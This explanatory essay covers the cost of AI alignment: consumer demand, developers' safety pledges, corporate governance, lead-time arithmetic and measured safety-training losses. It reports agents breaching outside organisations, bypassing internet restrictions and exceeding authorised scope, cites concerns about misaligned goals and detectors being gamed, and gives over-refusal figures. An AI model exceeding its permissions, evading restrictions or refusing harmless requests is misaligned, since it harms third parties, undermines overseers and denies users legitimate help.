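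Buyers can sometimes notice part of the difference in alignment. A sycophantic model, for example, flatters its users and agrees with them when it shouldn't. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people who had used a more sycophantic model were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it for a future task, although the evidence for this effect was weak. They also rated it slightly less useful and less enjoyable. Developers may therefore be able to reduce sycophancy without losing customers, at least near current levels. Newer technology mattered more than sycophancy, since people were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want GPT-5.2 than the older GPT-4o.

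### What people buy

More than 80% of Zou's respondents were concerned about how AI companies used their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant's developer trained models on what they typed. Zou thinks ignorance explains the gap better than indifference does, because people who knew the policy took more steps to protect themselves. Some of those steps, such as deleting old conversations, are free, so the 18% understates how many people act on their concern.

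Disapproval of AI doesn't keep people from using it either. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 36% to 47% in a year, despite young adults' adoption of the technology.

Researchers have long seen a similar gap in ethical consumption, where people say they would pay more for fairly produced goods and then buy cheaper ones. In *Consumer Demand for the Fair Trade Label*, Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015) tested how the label affected actual purchases in a large American grocery chain. It raised sales of two popular coffees by almost 10% when the price stayed the same. Sales of the more expensive labelled coffee held steady when the stores raised its price by 8%, but sales of the cheaper one fell by 30% when its price rose by 9%.

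The coffee experiment suggests that some buyers will pay an ethical premium, mostly those who already buy expensive products. In AI, these buyers might be banks and hospitals rather than people choosing the cheapest chatbot. Coffee drinkers could also rely on a label from a recognised body, but buyers of aligned AI have no such label.

What people say they would pay for AI help partly matches other measures of what they value. *LifeVal* (2026) ranked everyday activities by what people said they would pay for AI help with them, then compared the ranking with measures such as household spending and the wages of people who do the work. These outside measures accounted for about 40% of the variation (R² of about 0.4). Part of the mismatch is reasonable, because people may value help with their finances highly even though they spend little on financial advice. Survey answers are useful for comparing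 services, but a developer would be unwise to set prices by them.

Leike's example of DALL·E 2 concerns customers' actual choices. If more people adopted Stable Diffusion and Midjourney because of OpenAI's restrictions, customers were unwilling to accept even slightly lower performance. But Leike warned that this is only a correlation, and at least one other difference mattered, since anyone could download Stable Diffusion and run it for free, which would have attracted users whatever the restrictions. A better test would offer similar customers the same image generator at the same price, with and without the restrictions.

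### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing

Developers sometimes promise to commit resources to alignment before anyone forces them to. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, led the team. OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the work.

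Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI never gave its Superalignment team that share. Six people familiar with the team told him that its computing budget never came close to 20%, and that managers routinely rejected the team's requests for extra chips. OpenAI broke up the team of about 25 in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, after both its leaders resigned. Leike, one of the two, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". In 2026, Tech Brew summarised a New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at about 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

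Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. The promise was also ambiguous. One source said that nobody had explained whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it at the end. OpenAI had promised the computing to the problem of aligning superintelligence and expected several teams to contribute, so a shortfall in one team's budget doesn't prove that the company broke its promise. But if the 1–2% figure is right, other teams would have had to use almost all of the promised computing, and Kahn's sources don't describe that happening.

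Even if OpenAI had kept the promise in full, the computing it set aside would have shrunk as a share of its total, because the 20% applied only to the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's computing had doubled every year after that, the promised amount would have been 2.5% of the total by July 2026.

To OpenAI's credit, it made this promise before any catastrophe or public scandal had pushed it to. In practice, it gave up the work of about 25 people and a small amount of computing. It also stood to gain from the announcement, which invited machine-learning experts to apply for jobs on the team. A promise like this can attract staff and good publicity immediately, while the company doesn't have to provide the resources until later.

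### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out capability levels and the safety measures required at each. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate measures in place before reaching the next level. Taken literally, the pledge set no limit on the delay Anthropic would accept for safety, since the pause would have lasted until the measures were ready. But the company could revise the policy, and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments.

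Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor, the old rule required the company to stop training at a threshold unless it could be certain of safety, and the new version replaced this with more flexible responses. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, summarising a report in TIME, adds that the company now promises to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The longest delay Anthropic will accept therefore depends on how far behind its rivals are.

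Anthropic said it dropped the pledge because pausing alone could make the world less safe. In a policy passage quoted by PC Gamer, it warned that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", while responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research. The argument may be correct, but Anthropic could equally have made it in 2023, when it made the pledge. According to what its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME, AI progress and competition had since sped up. Anthropic thus withdrew its promise when keeping it had become a greater competitive disadvantage.

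Commercial pressure could explain the decision just as well as concern for safety, because either would lead a company to avoid falling behind. The headline of Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* points to another possible cause, placing the change "amid threats" from the US Department of Defense, but the timing alone doesn't show that the threats caused it.

The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), kept some burdens on the company and added others. It provides for a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review. These take up staff time and may produce embarrassing findings, but they are much less of a burden than stopping work on a new model for months. Anthropic dropped the pledge five months before it disclosed the incidents that led it to pause some of its work.

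### The pauses of 2026 and a shelved release

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations in badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Both companies slowed parts of their work in response.

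OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had also held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. It began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. The sacrifice was real but small, since two weeks would use up about 15% of a three-month lead over the nearest rival.

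Anthropic paused work in some training environments. It told Axios that it wanted time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the closed environments where it runs its agents. The company had previously argued that it did not immediately need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it described a pause of several weeks and said it had also halted cyber evaluations involving outside systems.

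Both companies paused after an incident, and they had reasons to do so that had little to do with the long-term future. A company whose agents have attacked a named business may face lawsuits, investigations and worried customers, so it might stop and repair its systems even if it had no interest in alignment. Some people in the industry gave part of the credit for the pauses to a letter, endorsed by both companies, that asked the US government to help build a way of slowing AI development. Fortune (2026) quotes the commentator Roon, widely believed to work at OpenAI, who wondered whether the pauses were a success for the letter and urged companies to act "proactively" next time.

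OpenAI announced another, broader pause in September. An agent in a training run got around a restriction on its internet access on 20 September, and the company stopped that run. It then said it would halt all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Press Trust of India gives this account in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), instead links the pause to incidents during the summer. In both accounts, the company again acted after its agents did something it hadn't authorised.

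The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that a developer will pay before the public suffers any harm. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. At the end of September, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved it because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI gave up the income from a new product within weeks of its planned launch because of its own tests.

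Self-interest could explain much of this decision too. Business customers don't want an agent that ignores the limits of its task, so releasing GPT-6.1 might have damaged OpenAI's sales and reputation. The company could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra, so it lost only the extra revenue the newer model would have brought in. And its tests took place after a summer of incidents that had shown what an agent could do outside its authorised scope. A harder test of OpenAI's willingness to pay would be a model with a fault that customers didn't mind and that threatened only other people.

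## The case for choosing who makes the decisions

Very few people make a decision like OpenAI's to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. A chief executive may make it alone, and a board of seven needs only four votes. In the earlier example of a market with a hundred buyers, sixty of the seventy unwilling buyers would have to change their minds before the chance of catastrophe fell below 10%. If the only seller refused to sell an unaligned system, none of them would have to.

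The third strategy therefore focuses on those few people. Its supporters try to put people who care about the long-term future into those positions, or to change what the people already in them care about. A person in such a position can also respond to events that no rule anticipated. Anthropic's pledge to pause lasted only until the company rewrote it, so the people who can rewrite such pledges may matter more than the wording.

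### Why concern for the future raises the tax a person accepts

In the first section's example, a selfish developer wouldn't spend $1 billion to cut the chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 1%, because it would bear only $10 billion of the loss and everyone else $90 billion. Now suppose that the person in charge gives other people's losses a weight of w, where 0 means ignoring them and 1 means counting them as much as the company's own. That person will pay if:

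0.04 × (10 + 90w) ≥ 1

This is true when w is at least 1/6. Someone who cares about strangers one-sixth as much as about the company will do work that a selfish owner would leave undone.

Counting people who haven't been born yet makes a much larger difference, especially to how long a delay a person will accept. Delay could harm people alive today, since about 60 million people die every year and advanced AI might save some of them. But human extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on a utilitarian view, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. His figure assumes that future lives count as much as present ones and that humanity could otherwise last for an extremely long time and spread through space. Someone who divides his figure by a million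 would still accept a delay of ten years.

How much a decision-maker will sacrifice to make AI aligned depends on their beliefs as well as their concern for the future. A person who cares deeply about the distant future but thinks AI is almost certainly safe will accept less delay than a selfish person who expects to die in an AI catastrophe. And if a delay would let a careless rival build the system first, concern for the future becomes a reason to hurry. Anyone choosing decision-makers for their values therefore also has to consider what those people believe about the risk and about their rivals.

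### Leading a company, joining one, or regulating it

A founder can choose colleagues, write the company's rules and decide who will hold its votes before large investors arrive. According to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Dario Amodei wrote most of OpenAI's charter, which commits it to developing powerful AI safely. He and six other former OpenAI employees then founded Anthropic with a different legal structure. Founders who wait may lose the chance. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's founders, who secured their votes before selling shares to the public, with Cloudflare's, who tried to secure theirs seven years after going public and ended up in court.

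A careful company can be useful without finishing first. It can pay for alignment research out of its income and develop safety practices that rivals copy. Its staff also gain experience that makes them credible candidates for jobs in government or at other companies. But staying near the front is expensive, which forces even a careful founder to raise enormous sums and sell products quickly.

Joining an existing company takes far fewer resources than starting one. An employee can lower the alignment tax, report a dangerous test result or argue for a delay, but somebody else usually controls the budget. When Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and he joined Anthropic later that month. His departure didn't give OpenAI's remaining safety staff more computing power, but it did move an experienced researcher to a company he trusted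 more.

Employees have more influence when many of them are ready to leave together. But owning shares in the company gives them a reason to oppose delay, which could make those shares less valuable. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), while most existing holders had to keep the rest for up to 180 days. An employee who has sold some shares has slightly less to lose from delay and can better afford to resign in protest.

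A government official can affect every company in a country at once. If a regulator makes all of them test their systems for six months longer, none falls behind a domestic rival. The official can also claim public authority, which no founder can. But the official needs a law that grants the power, depends on companies for much of the technical information, and may lose the post at the next election. The official also can't regulate foreign developers unless other governments cooperate.

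Boards and trusts work more slowly and at a greater distance from daily work. Their members may meet only occasionally and rely on executives to tell them what is happening, but they can hold legal powers that no employee has, such as the power to replace the chief executive, which OpenAI's board used in November 2023.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a company that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board kept control of the company and had no duty to increase shareholders' profits. Altman, the chief executive, helped design this arrangement so that commercial incentives wouldn't determine how OpenAI built powerful AI.

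OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying it had lost confidence in him. According to Time, Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's own staff then campaigned for his return. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, also signed it. Altman returned as chief executive after five days, and two of the directors who had removed him resigned.

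The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and no court overruled them, but they had no control over the people and money that made OpenAI valuable. If the staff had left, Microsoft would have had the researchers, the computing power and a licence to much of OpenAI's technology, so the same work could have continued with no nonprofit in charge. The board might have destroyed the company without delaying advanced AI by much.

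However, the episode is a poor test of willingness to pay the alignment tax, because nobody had asked the board to choose between releasing a risky model now and a safer one later. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for OpenAI. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm blamed the dismissal on a breakdown of trust, not on concern about product safety or the pace of development. Safety may still have played some part, since Helen Toner, one of the departing directors, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

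The directors also gave the staff very little explanation. A board that published evidence that a particular model was dangerous, and asked for six months to fix it, might keep far more of its researchers. The dismissal shows that a legal power can fail when employees and investors unite against its use, but it is much weaker evidence that a board would fail to impose a delay that some of them support.

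### The OpenAI Foundation after 2025

In late 2024 OpenAI proposed a reorganisation that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, whose offices oversee charities. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, and the reorganisation removed the old limits on investors' returns.

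Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published the terms on which she accepted the change. Under them, the Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety and security committee can order precautions and stop the release of a model, even if the model meets the company's own risk limits.

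These powers are strong on paper, and the committee's authority to stop a release directly addresses the alignment tax. But the overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's board weakens them. When the reorganisation took effect, almost all the same people, including Altman, sat on both. The terms gave OpenAI a year to ensure that at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, had no seat on the company's board. Even after that, most of the Foundation's directors could still be supervising themselves. The Foundation also relies on the value of its shares to pay for its charitable work, so a long delay to a release could cost it billions.

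The reorganisation is good evidence for the government route, because two state officials helped keep a legal control that OpenAI had planned to give up. It is not evidence that the Foundation will use its powers against the company's management, and the terms may not last. A critic interviewed by Fortune (2026) expected that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to relax the October 2025 agreement if it hurt the company's share price on the stock market. OpenAI had no plans to list its shares before 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026), so that pressure may come later.

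### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's version separates the overseers from the company more clearly. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats, and Anthropic says it designed the trust to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. The trustees choose their successors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that four seats were filled in October 2026. The trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

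The trust owns a single share, called Class T, which earns no money and has no expiry date. It lets the trustees elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The trustees also advise the board and the company's leaders. They can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but they can appoint directors who will. Under Anthropic's IPO prospectus, they also have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). So the trustees can't block a model that management wants to release, even if they consider it dangerous. They would have to persuade the directors or replace them, possibly within days.

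A majority of seats also gives less control while one of them is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026), records that the trust had filled only three of its four seats in early October 2026. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and an investors' representative. If the two groups had disagreed, the chief executive could have broken the three-to-three tie. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the fourth seat.

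*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a "failsafe" that has been in the design from the start. It lets a large enough majority of stockholders amend the trust's arrangements without the trustees' consent, and the required majority grows over time. Anthropic hadn't published the trust agreement by early October 2026, so outsiders struggled to judge how secure the trustees' position was.

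Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. After the listing, the trust still chooses four directors, but the seven co-founders have a new Class F share, held through a company they jointly own. That single share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters and elects the other three directors. Selling more shares to the public can't dilute its vote. If most of the founders can't agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the public's shares. The share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The Legal 500 notes that the first draft of the prospectus contained no such share and left control with the trust.

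This protects Anthropic from outside investors, who can't outvote either group. It is more doubtful whether it protects the trust, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees. The trust's control of the board also exempts Anthropic from some of Nasdaq's usual rules. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company used an exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominations and corporate governance committee, which would otherwise have had to be independent of management.

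| | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | Elects and removes four of seven | Appoints and removes all |
| Chief executive | Can act only through directors | Can act only through directors |
| Stopping a release | No direct power | Its safety committee can order it |
| Financial stake | None | About 26% of shares in October 2025 |
| Overlap with the company's board | None among the four trustees | Almost complete in October 2025 |
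| Stock-market listing | November 2026 | None planned before 2027 |

Anthropic's trustees are more independent than the OpenAI Foundation but have less power. Neither body has publicly overruled its company's management to delay a model.

### How much delay a lead can buy

Suppose that a project would take 24 months without alignment and that alignment adds 50%, the kind of figure Yudkowsky has suggested. The leader would then finish its aligned system in month 36. A rival that is six months behind and skips alignment would finish in month 30, six months before the leader. The leader can't take the full 12 extra months on its own without being overtaken, however much its founders, directors and trustees care about alignment.

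If T is the length of the project without alignment, t the tax as a share of that time, and L the lead, the leader can pay alone only when:

t × T ≤ L

A developer with a six-month lead on a 24-month project can accept an alignment tax of at most 25% without falling behind. If alignment would add 12 months, researchers could close the gap by halving the tax. Developers could also do half of the alignment work while building the system, leaving six months of it for the end.

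Careful people at the rival company would help just as much. If the rival added six months of alignment work of its own, both companies would finish at month 36. So a supporter of this strategy might do better to place a cautious executive at the rival than to find an even more cautious one for the first company.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, held a very demanding version of this view. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, described it in the introduction to *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, a list he wrote in 2017. He and Yudkowsky expected the first developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, to keep finding problems that forced them to rebuild large parts of their systems. Humanity would therefore need a highly safety-conscious group with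 many more resources than its rivals, a lead of more than a year, and enough secrecy to keep that lead.

Soares lists problems that could take up the year. In one case, the developers want an alarm that sounds when the system considers something forbidden, but its internal workings are too obscure for them to recognise such thoughts, so they have to rebuild the system in a form they can read. In another, they learn that its goals differ from theirs and find no way to direct it towards the right one. In a third, outsiders can trick or blackmail the system, and making it resistant takes many months. Soares also warned that, after finding such a fault, a team could remove the symptoms until its detectors stopped going off, without fixing the cause.

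Secrecy matters because a lead can disappear much faster than it grew. A leader that is twelve months ahead has just enough time for the 50% tax. If a rival steals its finished but unaligned model at month 24, the lead falls to zero and any delay puts the leader behind. Publishing ideas also shortens the lead, though more gradually, which is why the MIRI account counts unpublished ideas as part of the lead.

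Even a successful group would have limited time before others built their own system without the same precautions. In the MIRI account, the group would therefore "stabilize the game board" by using its aligned AI to stop anyone else from destroying the world. That is far more ambitious than delaying a product, and a private group would be doing it on behalf of people who never chose the group.

No developer seemed to have close to the required lead in 2026. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic struggling relative to OpenAI within a single quarter. If MIRI was right about the conditions, the present strategy of placing careful people in several competing companies falls well short of them. A more modest version has better prospects, because a cautious developer a few months ahead could make a decisive difference if alignment needs three extra months or if AI systems can do much of the work themselves.

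### Whether careful people stay careful

A person who would accept a large alignment tax before taking charge of a company may not accept it afterwards. Each of Anthropic's seven founders held about 240 million shares before the listing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the offer price of $83, each holding was worth about $20 billion, of which each founder sold about $280 million. A delay that reduced the share price by 10% would cost each of them almost $2 billion on paper.

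The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. That greatly reduces their selfish interest in the share price, but a founder who plans to spend billions on good causes still has an altruistic reason to want a high price. This motive may be easier to act on than greed because it feels respectable.

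Anthropic's spending commitments may put more pressure on the company than its founders' wealth does. By the time it listed, it had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is more than 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Only $69.8 billion was due within a year, and the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could afford to hold back one model for several months. But the later payments make sense only if revenue grows enormously, so management will find it harder each year to consider a long delay.

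Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its mission might lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, which should make it harder for them to complain when it does. But as Mowshowitz reads the same document, Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He says it told investors that it wouldn't slow down alone and would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to improve AI.

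Supporters answer that this is why legal structures matter. Trustees with no shares don't get richer when a model is released early, and investors who can't outvote the founders can't fire them for waiting. The protection is only partial, because the directors the trustees elect may still have money at stake. One of these directors, Reed Hastings, owns a small stake, and a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the offering.

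The way leaders are selected can do as much damage as the temptations they face. Suppose 100 ambitious people all say they would delay a dangerous system, and 50 of them mean it. Investors and boards prefer candidates who promise rapid growth, so they promote 3 in 10 of the people who don't mean it and only 1 in 10 of those who do. Of the 20 who reach the top, 15 wouldn't delay, so the share of sincere people has fallen from a half to a quarter without anyone changing their mind.

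The remedy is to judge candidates by what they have already given up, and to fill some posts with people who didn't compete for them. A trustee invited from another career was selected by a different process from a founder who raised billions, though not necessarily a better one. Trustees who choose their successors may prefer agreeable people, and executives who can influence the choice have a reason to prefer them too.

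### New racers, bad judgement and a missing mandate

Critics' best evidence is that three attempts to put careful people in charge of AI produced companies that are now leading competitors. DeepMind's founders were worried about the dangers of advanced AI when they started it in 2010. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google, which had bought DeepMind, to develop such technology alone. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they had a different approach to safety.

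Under the lead-time rule, a leader that is twelve months ahead on a 24-month project can accept a 50% alignment tax. If a new company gets within three months of the leader, that falls to 12.5%, unless the newcomer would also wait. The new company may have careful founders, but the leader has to be confident of that before it slows down.

The usual reply is that other companies would have entered the race anyway, since most people working on advanced AI aren't motivated by fear of it, and that a careful company can limit the harm by releasing nothing more advanced than its rivals already sell. That reply was stronger when Anthropic was small. A company with $33.24 billion of revenue in nine months gives others plenty of reason to spend more on catching up, whatever its founders intended. The size of the effect is unknown, because nobody can observe a history without these companies. But the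 pattern should make supporters wary of founding a fourth company when they could join an existing one or enter government without adding a competitor.

Concern for the future doesn't guarantee good judgement either. In 2023, OpenAI's directors badly misjudged how the staff would react. Anthropic's trustees have long experience of health programmes, national security, economics and physics, but Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. Anthropic lists AI safety among the trustees' fields, yet none of the four who held seats in October 2026 had made a career in it. They might be excellent at spotting a dishonest executive but unable to tell whether a model's test results justify a delay. They could hire independent technical advisers, but the advisers would need the company's cooperation to examine its models.

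People with strong convictions can also go wrong in a way that others find hard to correct. A leader who believes that only their own company can be trusted with advanced AI will think every delay helps someone worse, and will see almost any decision to go faster as a sacrifice for humanity. Such a leader might carry on even if a model threatened to bankrupt the company, when an ordinary profit-seeking executive might stop.

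The last objection is that even if the people chosen were honest and wise, a small group with similar views would decide how much risk everyone else should bear. Nobody elected Anthropic's founders or trustees, and in the prospectus the company told buyers of its public shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". The users of its models have no vote. Supporters point out that the alternative is usually another unelected board that answers to investors, and that a board which delays a dangerous system imposes less on the public than one which releases it.

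That defence works for caution but not for the MIRI plan, in which one group uses its AI to prevent everyone else from building a dangerous system, because other people would have to live under rules they had no part in making. Government posts are the only route that gives the public a say, since voters can remove the people who appoint an official. But voters can also remove a careful official who has delayed a popular product, so this route gives a cautious person the least security.

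## How much alignment costs in today's systems

If the alignment tax is already close to zero, developers need little persuading to align their models, and it matters less who runs them. Some published measurements put the tax near zero, but in others safety training halves a model's reasoning ability. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers trained the model and what they counted as a loss.

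### Test scores

One of the first measurements came from Anthropic. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores of language models, ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, with and without a 4,600-word text placed before every request. The text contained 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, and a model that continued the pattern would behave like that assistant.

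On two tests of writing Python code, the smaller models did significantly worse with the text, apparently because it confused them, while the two largest did noticeably better. On Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the text slightly lowered the scores of models of every size, but the format of the questions affected scores much more than the text did.

The text also filled more than half of the 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the models could take in at once, each time it was used. Askell and colleagues avoided this by training the models to behave as if the text were there, and human raters preferred the models that were given the text only about 53% of the time. This was a mild form of alignment, with no example of the assistant refusing a dangerous request, and the researchers warned that more intensive methods might carry a larger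 alignment tax.

InstructGPT's losses in reading and translation soon confirmed this, and researchers later found much larger losses in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from an ordinary chat model. Reasoning training had made it much better at hard problems but had also raised its share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%. The team tried to restore its safety with five rounds of training on 1,000 examples. They used two sets of examples, DirectRefusal and SafeChain. In DirectRefusal, a short, fixed piece of thinking leads straight to a refusal, while in SafeChain the model reasons at length first.

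Safety training with DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but average accuracy on two mathematics tests and a graduate-level science test fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. The original chat model had scored 40.8% before reasoning training, so the safety training more than cancelled the gain from that training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the test questions.

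Safety training can also make a model less capable without making it safer. When Huang and colleagues trained another reasoning model, LIMO32B, on SafeChain, its science score fell by 8 points and its share of harmful answers rose slightly. A DeepSeek model lost only 1 point from the same training. SafeChain's examples came from a related DeepSeek model, so the team suspected that examples do less damage when they resemble the writing of the model being trained.

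Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested that idea by having the model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before it was trained on them. The average reasoning score of s1.1-7B fell by 39 points with the original DirectRefusal examples but by only 9 with the rewritten ones, and the model was nearly as safe. Rewriting helped less with another set of examples, STAR-1, where it recovered about 3 of the 17 points lost.

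### Recent methods that report almost no loss

*ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on safety examples that the model writes itself. The researchers tell the model that a request is harmful and that it should refuse, discard bad responses with a separate safety model, and train on the rest, along with the model's normal answers to harmless requests. They tried this on seven models of up to 8 billion parameters. Four improved at reasoning, by as much as 3.5 points, and the other three lost a point or less.

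Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained models for safety with reinforcement learning and removed the part of each update that would harm reasoning, an approach related to null-space projection. Their three smaller models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) ended within 1.5 points of their original average on mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

The table compares these results. The studies used different tests, so only rows from the same study are directly comparable.

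| Study | Model | Safety training | Average ability score (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 63.4 → 32.5 | 60.4 → 0.8 |
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 63.4 → 56.3 | 60.4 → 30.8 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal | 57.8 → 18.5 | 55.1 → 1.2 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal, rewritten | 57.8 → 48.7 | 55.1 → 1.9 |
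| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | ThinkSafe | 76.1 → 78.4 | 35.1 → 9.1 |
| Lee and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | ThinkSafe | 69.2 → 69.6 | 57.0 → 40.2 |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | SAVeR² | 65.5 → 64.8 | 49.8 → 0.4 |

ThinkSafe did not reduce the DeepSeek model's reasoning ability, but the model still gave harmful answers to 40% of the test requests. SAVeR² almost eliminated harmful answers, but it also increased wrongful refusals, which the table does not show. Sun and colleagues also tested the 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of harmless requests, many of them worded to look dangerous. The model wrongly refused 4.67% of them before safety training and 47.67% afterwards. Extra training on harmless requests lowered this to 22.33%, still almost five times the original rate.

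The paper claims to eliminate the safety tax, but its definition of the tax includes only lost reasoning performance, not wrongful refusals. The model in the table appears to be the version that refused almost half of the harmless requests, since their safety scores match. Customers would send far fewer borderline requests than these tests contain, but many would still consider this model a worse product.

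Lee and colleagues found the same thing when they tried DirectRefusal on Qwen3-8B. They trained only a small set of added parameters, and the model's reasoning score rose by 2 points, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.4% to 37.6%. When Xie and colleagues retrained all of s1.1-7B's parameters on the same kind of examples, its reasoning score fell by 39 points. The models also differ, so the comparison doesn't show that the training method caused the difference, but it suggests that safety training has no single performance tax.

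The choice of tests can determine whether the tax is positive or negative. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) reports how another safety method changed the scores of four small models on five tests. On four of the tests, the changes were small, and three of the models scored slightly lower on average. Every model gained between 9 and 14 points on the fifth, TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model avoids repeating common falsehoods. With TruthfulQA included, all four models' average scores rose. But truthfulness is arguably part of alignment, so including TruthfulQA counts a benefit of alignment as a reduction in the tax.

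Differences in how a model is tested can change its score by more than the alignment tax does. Before any safety training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B scored 49.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems when Lee and colleagues tested it, and 56.7% when Sun and colleagues did. This 7-point gap is larger than the average loss either team reports for its own method. The recent results are good evidence that refusal training doesn't have to ruin a model's reasoning, but they are too imprecise to show whether the tax is 1% or zero.

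### Safety classifiers and wrongly refused requests

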